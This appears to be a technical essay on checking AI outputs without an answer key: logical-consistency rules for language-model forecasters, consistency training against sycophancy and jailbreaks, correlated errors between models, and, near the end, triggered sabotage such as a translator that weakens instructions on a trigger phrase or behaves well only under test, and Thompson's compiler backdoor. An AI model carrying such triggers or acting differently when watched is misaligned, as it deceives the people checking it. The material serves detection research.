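| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q |
| And | F(P and Q) is no larger than F(P) or F(Q), and no smaller than F(P) + F(Q) − 1 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is no smaller than F(P) or F(Q), and no larger than F(P) + F(Q) |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
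| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

Some rules are easier than others for a useless forecaster to satisfy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten, failing only But (0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5), Cond (0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5) and CondCond. A forecaster that treats one imagined future as certain can pass all ten, for the same reason that a coherent but false account of France passed every logical test earlier.

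### Measuring inconsistency by guaranteed profit

A language model's probabilities are almost never exactly consistent with each other, so the tester needs to measure how inconsistent they are. Paleka and colleagues use the guaranteed profit that a trader could make from the inconsistency.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells it one ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Economists call such a riskless profit arbitrage, and philosophers call the set of bets a Dutch book.

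At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, and any inconsistency, however tiny, would earn an unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market in which prices move as the trader trades. A trader who moves a price from a to b earns ln b − ln a if the event happens and ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − a) if it doesn't. Let the trader move the event's price to p and the price of its negation to 1 − p, so that the two agree. The total profit is

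- ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4) if the event happens;
- ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal, at p ≈ 0.449. Both amounts are then about 0.010, which is the arbitrage measure for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers count any set of forecasts whose measure reaches 0.01 as a violation.

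Forecasts of 0.50 for an event and 0.51 for its negation score only about 0.0001, so ordinary noise barely affects the score. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as 0.50 and 0.60 do, but score higher, at 0.057. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second gives 1%, which is a far more serious disagreement than one between 50% and 60%.

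OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, reached the threshold on more than half of the negation pairs.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues used questions whose outcomes were already known, but which the models had not seen in training, to compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

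The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1, some with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. The table shows the correlation, across forecasters, between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions made from news reports |
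|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only Cond, CondCond and And correlated well with accuracy on both sets. On the news questions, Cond, CondCond and But had the highest correlations, and they are the only rules that a forecaster can't satisfy by always answering 50%. This may be a coincidence, but it makes sense that a rule is more informative if hedging doesn't satisfy it.

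These are system-level results from a small group of models, and better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The ten rules together had only slightly higher correlations than the exam. Their correlations were clearly higher (0.85 and 0.66) on a second measure, which compares each inconsistency with the amount that sampling noise would produce.

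In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that questions written after the event, including the news questions in the 2024 experiment, can give away the answer, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. They also describe a reckless strategy that checks based on the rules of probability would miss, because its forecasts are consistent with each other. In September 2024, a forecaster could have assumed that one presidential candidate was certain to win and based all its forecasts for 2025 on that. If the guess was right, the forecaster would have beaten others who allowed for both outcomes.

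Later studies broadly support the correlation. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies an arbitrage measure to stock market forecasts and finds that more coherent models are more accurate on average. It also finds that incoherence is common and often large, especially when the questions have many logical connections. However, most models did very well on the two rules in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a forecasting benchmark. Under one of these rules, for example, a model must not give bitcoin a higher chance of ending 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000. A tester who used only such simple rules would now find few faults, just as GPT-4 passed most negation tests but failed tests of Bayes' rule.

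### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster:

1. Take a question and write a logically related one, such as its negation.
2. Ask the model for both forecasts.
3. Replace them with the consistent forecasts that the arbitrage calculation produces.
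4. Return the new forecast for the original question.

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, it would return about 45%. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the base model and applied the procedure up to four times over. They tested only a few rules because the cost grows very fast. Four rounds with all ten rules would have cost about $2,500 per question. After four rounds, the results on the news questions were:

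| Rule enforced | Average violation of that rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The program became much more consistent on whichever rule it enforced. But enforcing negation made it less consistent overall, more than doubled its violations of Cond, and made its forecasts worse. Enforcing paraphrase or ExpEvidence improved the Brier score slightly. Paleka and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not reliably improve. The small gain from enforcing paraphrase may have little to do with logic, since the procedure averages several forecasts of the same event, which reduces random error.

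It may seem odd that negation did harm, because the arbitrage calculation guarantees an improvement whatever happens. The guarantee covers the related forecasts *together*, not the one that the user asked for. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, replaced by 0.449 and 0.551, the Brier scores change like this:

| Outcome | Original question | Negated question | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.250 → 0.303 | 0.360 → 0.303 | 0.610 → 0.606 |
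| Event doesn't happen | 0.250 → 0.202 | 0.160 → 0.202 | 0.410 → 0.404 |

The sum improves in both rows, but if the event happens, the forecast that the user wanted gets worse. On average, the adjustment helps the original forecast only if the related forecast contains useful information. If the model is worse at negated questions, adjusting the original forecast to fit the negated one can make the original less accurate.

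### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasoning

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that this happens. They asked GPT-5.1 to forecast 1,587 questions and their negations, and let it search the web for news published before each question's release date. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negated ones, although a question and its negation concern the same event.

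They illustrate the difficulty with an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts contradict each other, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction has made it wrong. We can't tell which case applies from the numbers alone, but the reasons behind them might help, for example if one forecast rests on recent polls and the other on a vague impression of the economy.

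Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as a reconciler. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a group of related ones: the negation, sometimes a full set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately and explained its reasoning. The reconciler read the whole group, with the forecasts and explanations, and produced new forecasts. Its training gave about equal weight to three aims:

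- a low Brier score on past questions with known outcomes;
- few violations of the rules;
- staying close to GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

They compared it with several simpler methods on questions that appeared between May and July 2026. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative figures are improvements. "Sums" are forecasts that should add up to 100%, and "chains" are forecasts that should rise or stay level from one event to the next.

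| Method | Brier score | Violations, sums | Violations, chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 given the forecasts and told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Projection (the smallest change that satisfies the rules) | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Telling GPT-5.1 to obey the consistency rules made its forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Projection, which moves the forecasts to the nearest set that obeys the rules, also made them perfectly consistent and improved accuracy slightly. Projection is also safer, because it can never raise the total squared error over a whole group of related questions. Real outcomes always obey the rules, so projection cannot move the forecasts further from them. Telling a model to obey the rules has no such guarantee, because the model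 can produce any consistent forecasts, including bad ones.

The reconciler had the best Brier score, but averaging ten runs achieved most of the gain without using any logical relation, and the difference between the two could be chance. To find out what made the reconciler work, Yuan and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Version of the reconciler | Brier score | Violations, sums | Violations, chains |
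|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for violations in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No explanations to read | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

Removing the consistency penalty, or even the related questions, made no significant difference to accuracy. Removing the explanations eliminated more than two thirds of the gain in accuracy, though the forecasts stayed nearly as consistent. The gain came mainly from a model trained on real outcomes to weigh evidence. The penalty made the forecasts more consistent, which is useful in itself to anyone basing decisions on several forecasts at once.

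Training for accuracy alone has uneven effects on consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions made from news reports and rewarded it for accurate and well-judged probabilities. Its forecasts improved, and its average arbitrage violation across the ten rules fell by 15%. Violations of the And rule fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%, so a tester using only the negation rule would have concluded that training made the model worse.

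### Consistency as a training signal

The reconciler learned from known outcomes. Other researchers have tried training on consistency alone, hoping that only a model's representation of truth would be logically consistent.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called contrast-consistent search. It estimates whether a text is true from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while reading the text. The researchers turn a question such as "Is the Earth larger than the Moon?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". They record the activations for both and remove the general difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns a text's activations into a probability that the text is true.

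The training uses no right answers. If the probe gives probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the two texts, it tries to minimise

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement would meet that condition, so the second term penalises it. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that the resulting probe can accurately classify statements as true or false, which researchers confirm afterwards with an answer key.

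*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues that many features besides truth satisfy this formula. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. It could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the number is even, and do the reverse when it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and show no uncertainty, so the formula gives this probe a perfect score. A hundred questions can be assigned answers in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and the formula scores all of them equally.

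A simple probe can't express most of these patterns, so it tends to find whichever one is most prominent in the activations, which may or may not be the truth. If every prompt quoted somebody's opinion, for example, the probe could learn to report whether that person would say yes. The same paper shows that such probes do pick up prominent features instead of the truth, and predicts similar trouble for other consistency-based methods. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by sorting the activations into clusters and evening out the differences between the clusters before training the probe. This can remove a misleading feature, but the formula still doesn't favor truth over whatever features remain.

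A newer method, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), goes beyond checking whether pairs of answers agree. A model labels a large set of unlabelled examples so that the labels don't contradict one another and also help predict one another. In the version for large sets, the model first labels everything, and a program resolves any contradictions. The researchers then split the examples into parts, train the model on all but one part, and have it relabel the remaining part. They repeat this for every part and for several rounds.

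*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and related methods have matched training on correct labels. Its theoretical explanation is that the most coherent set of answers is the one the pretrained model can describe most briefly, and that preferring brief descriptions protects against overfitting (learning accidental features of the training examples). The argument depends on how closely the pretrained model fits the process that produced its data. It gives good reason to expect sensible answers on subjects the model has learned well, but if the model has absorbed a widespread misconception, that misconception may be the most coherent answer.

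Consistency training has the more modest aim of stopping irrelevant parts of a prompt from changing the answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) applies it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion, and to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in special text to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. In one version, the model answers a plain question, and the researchers then train it to give the same answer when a misleading hint or jailbreak text is added. The other version trains the model's activations to match instead of its words. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally, and the first worked better against jailbreaks.

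Researchers have since extended the approach. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies it to other internal parts of the model and to four more kinds of pressure, including long hostile conversations. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs a direct harmful request, which the model already refuses, with a jailbreak version of it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several experiments in which training also made a model's probabilities more coherent.

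Consistency training is well suited to refusals because the model's response to the direct request is usually the one its developers want. For factual questions, it trains the model to keep the answer it gives without pressure, which may be wrong.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency scores could learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate. Training on round-trip scores carries the same risk. They suggest training a second model to invent checks that the first is likely to fail. That would make the checks harder to game, but it would not add any facts from outside the model.

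Training a model to answer consistently can also remove the disagreement that would have exposed an error. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose of a drug when asked plainly and the right dose when the user mentions having read a different figure. A tester who tried both prompts would see two different doses and look the drug up. Training the model to repeat its plain answer makes it give the wrong dose both times, so the tester sees no discrepancy to investigate.

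## Errors shared by repeated runs and by different models

To catch an error that a system makes consistently, a tester can give the same input to a second program that does the same job and treat any difference between the outputs as a failure. Patel and Hierons (2018) describe this as N-version testing in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*. It works less well the more often the two programs make the same mistake.

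### Twenty-seven versions of one program

By the 1980s, engineers were running pairs of separately written programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signals. Some argued that testers could accept any output that two such programs agreed on, because the two were unlikely to have the same faults. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

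Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, working from the same specification under instructions not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

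The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, according to the paper's statistics. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those inputs too.

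One shared fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two, and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and rounding, not to the specification.

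Two programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong outputs, so comparing them would still have exposed some of these failures. A comparison would therefore have missed at most 1,255 cases.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small. They also cited their own study of six flight-control programs at UCLA, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

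Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that counting identical faults was the wrong test because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested whether programs fail independently, and its 64-page specification had told the programmers which algorithms to use. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

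The reply also gives figures for the benefit of adding a second and third version. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. Voting removed about 94% of the failures, but it was still far less reliable than independence would predict. If the programs had failed independently, their 27 failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on about one input in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for life-critical software, where failures must be extremely rare.

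### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They asked each for one program in each of three languages, Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

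More than half of the programs never failed. The 21 that failed make 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of the 121, the two programs were written in different programming languages or by different companies' agents.

The most common fault was again geometric. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much too large. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius were 8, a program with this fault would wrongly answer that the points don't fit.

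Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but most of that improvement came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, not much worse than the three-program votes.

### Repeated runs of one model

A user with only one language model can still ask it the same question several times. A model that knows the answer should keep repeating it, while a model that is guessing should give different answers. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, is based on this idea. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests for language models, uses a version with these steps:

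1. Take the factual statements in the model's answer.
2. Have the model answer again ten times, at a setting that makes its answers vary more.
3. Ask a judge model whether each new answer supports each statement.
4. Treat a statement with little support as a possible hallucination.

Semantic entropy, from the same year, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The tester samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

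H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose a model names the capital of France ten times. If it says Paris six times, Lyon three times and Nice once, the entropy of its answers, H, is about 0.90 nats. If it gives the same answer every time, H is 0, the lowest possible value, whether that answer is Paris or Lyon.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy separately on errors that vary between samples and errors that don't. They called an error self-consistent if the model repeated the same wrong meaning in 15 further samples. When the errors varied, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in 82–92% of random pairs, depending on the model and the questions. When the errors were self-consistent, the figure was only 36–54%, near or below the 50% expected by chance.

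That result is almost true by definition, since a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero and no right answer can score lower. The more informative finding is that, in two families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. As models improve, repetition may therefore reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors.

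Voting among repeated runs has the same weakness. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that a typical model's errors were almost perfectly correlated across repeated runs, and that taking a majority vote of three runs gained almost nothing.

### Disagreement between programs for one task

Repeated runs are easier to compare when the model writes code, because the tester can run the programs. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write ten Python programs for each task and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. They define incoherence as the probability that two randomly chosen programs for the task give different outputs on a random input. If every input has one right output, incoherence is at most twice the error rate, by the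 bound ε ≥ d/2 from the discussion of disagreement rates.

The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming exercises. Both have known solutions, so the researchers could count the errors that the comparison missed:

| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Error rate, tasks where no disagreement appeared | 19% | 5% |
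| Share of tasks with errors where the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Rank correlation between incoherence and error, across tasks | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Ranking the models by the share of tasks with any disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share with any error, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

The 69% detection figure counts tasks, not programs, and a disagreement among the ten programs doesn't show which of them is wrong. The results are therefore weaker for a single program than the figure might suggest.

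Valentin and colleagues also say that the method gives no false alarms. They infer this from the theorem rather than from counting false alarms, and it assumes that each task has only one correct behaviour. If a task asks for the average of a list without mentioning empty lists, one program might return zero and another might report an error, and both could be acceptable. Ambiguity could also account for some of the 19% error rate on MBPP, because all ten programs may follow a reasonable reading of the task that differs from the one used in the official solution.

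Extra samples soon add little for their cost. With GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per task revealed errors in 40% of the tasks that had them, ten revealed errors in 72%, and fifty in 81%. Going from ten to fifty raised the cost of the whole test from about $9 to $44. With ten programs, making the model's output more random raised the share from 71% to about 80% at almost no extra cost. Some of that gain may be artificial, because randomness can cause new mistakes, and mistakes that vary between programs are the easiest to detect.

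### What agreement with a second model is worth

Suppose two models answer multiple-choice questions with one right and three wrong options, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they give the same wrong answer in

0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

of cases. If the second model instead repeats the first one's error half the time, the figure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The difference matters a great deal to a user who accepts the first model's answer whenever the second agrees:

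| | Independent errors | Half of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both models give the same wrong answer | 1.3% | 10% |
| First model's errors that pass | 6.7% | 50% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 2% | 11–12.5% |

The last figure is a range because it depends on where the second model makes its other mistakes. The two models' accuracy is the same in both columns, so a user can't tell from accuracy alone how likely an answer is to be correct when the models agree.

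In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong option. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

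These percentages leave out cases where only one model is wrong, so they don't directly give the share of errors that would pass. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, 60% agreement means that 30% of the first model's errors pass. If it is wrong on 80% of them, 48% pass.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes those cases. It takes every comparison in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. This share ranged from 2% to 47% across four illustrated pairs of models answering hard science questions, so results from one pair are a poor guide to another. For comparison, the models in the example above would score about 4% if their errors were independent and at least 33% if half of the errors were repeated.

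Larger groups of models can also contain much less evidence than their numbers suggest. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent models they are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. If the nine chose the same wrong label on each of the 51 items, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 when small models made rough numerical estimates,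 so 30 of them were worth fewer than two independent models.

Even ideal systems would share some errors. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error, although neither reasoned badly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is more informative than the 0.77 alone, because the same surprises affect human forecasters too.

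### Whether stronger models share more errors

On exam-style questions, more accurate models appear to agree more often on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found this pattern even after accounting for the models' developer and, where known, their size and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend when it compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers.

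A later study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), measured how strongly models' errors correlate when they judge which of two answers is better. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between Google's own Gemini models (0.40), but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. A weaker second model can therefore provide more independent evidence than another leading model, although according to the study this doesn't always produce the most accurate majority vote.

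Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the trend. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, and this should happen more often with more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists errors in the key and similar training texts as possible causes of the correlations it reports.

Fewer errors can also pass in total when the models share a larger proportion of them. Suppose two better models are each wrong 5% of the time, and the second repeats 80% of the first one's errors. They give the same wrong answer in 4% of cases, compared with 10% for the weaker pair above. But comparing them catches at most one in five of the first model's errors, instead of one in two, so adding the second model helps the user less.

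In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. The stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of the pattern on multiple-choice questions. Weaker models shared simple faults, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models wrote none. The study left out the largest models, and it counted failures on the same test as shared even when the wrong outputs differed, so its results don't directly contradict those from multiple-choice questions.

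### Another model or another run

Nogueira and colleagues also compared majority votes among programs from one model with votes among programs from several. They calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent. Votes among three programs from one model achieved 27% of that gain, and votes among three from different models achieved 44%. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%. Changing the prompt made little difference.

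A second model is therefore more useful than a second run, but it may be less useful than a better model. The best single model in the study, GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.98 on the programs that passed initial screening, and no combination beat it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

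The legal study looks more encouraging if the models' answers are used to flag possible errors rather than to choose an answer by majority. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7%, so at least one model disagreed with it in about nine tenths of those cases. A user who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would have caught most of the majority's errors, but would also have looked up many questions that the majority got right.

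Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested whether a second model helps to detect hallucinations. They first estimated the limit of how well hallucinations can be detected from agreement between one model's repeated answers, by training a neural network on questions with known answers. Existing methods, including semantic entropy, were already close to that limit. Adding answers from a second model raised it, in some cases even when the second model was weaker than the first. *SAC3*, a detector described in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, combines a second model with rewording of the question.

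Tan and colleagues give a reason why a second model helps. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure comes from one pair of models and excludes cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time. They also trained an error detector on the second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested, and the gains tended to be largest when the second model was bigger and from a different family.

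To save money, Xue and colleagues propose consulting a second model on only some questions. Their procedure first measures how much the original model's answers to a question disagree with each other. It reports a hallucination if they disagree strongly, accepts the answer if they agree closely, and consults the second model only for cases in between. This saves much of the cost with little loss of accuracy on average, but if the original model consistently repeats an error, the procedure accepts it without consulting the second model.

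## Deliberate sabotage and hidden triggers

A saboteur can choose which errors to make and when. Suppose a manufacturer suspects somebody has tampered with the program that translates its tractor manuals from English into Spanish. What a consistency check could reveal depends on how the sabotage works.

The program might damage every translation, for example by weakening every "must" to "should". Rewording the English would not reveal this, because every version would come back weakened in the same way. A round trip might reveal it if the back-translator kept the weaker word, as Oksanen's small model usually did before he trained it on the manuals. This kind of sabotage is also the easiest for a person to find, since a bilingual reader could see it on almost any page of the manual.

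The program might instead weaken instructions only when the English contains a trigger, such as the phrase "in the event of". It translates pages without the phrase correctly, so checking them doesn't reveal the sabotage. On a page with the phrase, a round trip works no better or worse than before, but rewording may now catch the sabotage too. If the tester changes "in the event of fire" to "if there is a fire", the program translates the sentence correctly, and the two Spanish versions differ on whether the driver must leave the cab or only should.

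A system that produces both sides of the comparison is harder to catch. It could translate "must" into the Spanish for "should" and then restore "must" when translating back, so the round trip would look perfect. If it could recognise a test, it could also translate accurately during the test and not afterwards. The guarantees for fixed programs don't cover a system that adapts like this.

### Thompson's compiler

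The best-understood example of triggered sabotage is more than forty years old. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, described a harmful change to a compiler that leaves no trace in any source code. The compiler for the C language was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson exploited this in four steps:

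1. He changed the compiler's source so that it recognised the source of "login", the Unix program that checks passwords. It then compiled "login" to accept either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew.
2. He added a second change, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source with the normal compiler and installed the result as the official one.
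4. He deleted both changes from the source.

The source of "login" and the compiler now shows nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source still produces a corrupted compiler, because the installed one recognises the source and puts both changes back. Every other program compiles normally.

Wheeler reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010, first published in 2005) that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and the group never detected it. Thompson had also corrupted the disassembler, the tool someone would use to inspect the compiled program.

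An obvious test is to have the compiler compile its own source and see whether it reproduces itself. Write A for the compiler as installed, s for its source, and c(s, X) for the program that results when compiler X compiles s. The test is whether

c(s, A) = A.

An unmodified compiler passes, and so does Thompson's, because it includes both changes when it rebuilds itself. The relation does not distinguish the two compilers, just as the linearity relation does not distinguish 2x from 3x.

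Wheeler considers it extremely unlikely that comparing two compilers on many random programs would expose an attack like this one. A random program would have to resemble "login" or the compiler closely enough to set off a trigger.

### Compiling twice

The remedy is a second compiler, T, that doesn't react to the same triggers. Compiling s with T and comparing the result with A isn't enough, because two compilers normally turn the same source into different machine instructions even when neither is sabotaged, and proving that two long sequences of instructions do the same thing is very hard.

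Henry Spencer proposed a way around this in 1998, and Wheeler developed it under the name diverse double-compiling. The tester first confirms that A can reproduce itself, and then takes three further steps:

1. Compile s with T. Call the result B₁ = c(s, T).
2. Compile s again, this time with B₁. Call the result B₂ = c(s, B₁).
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁'s instructions are quite different from A's because T generated them, but B₁ should do what the source specifies. If A also does, the two compilers must produce the same output from the same input, so c(s, B₁) = c(s, A). The tester already knows that c(s, A) = A, so B₂ = c(s, B₁) = A.

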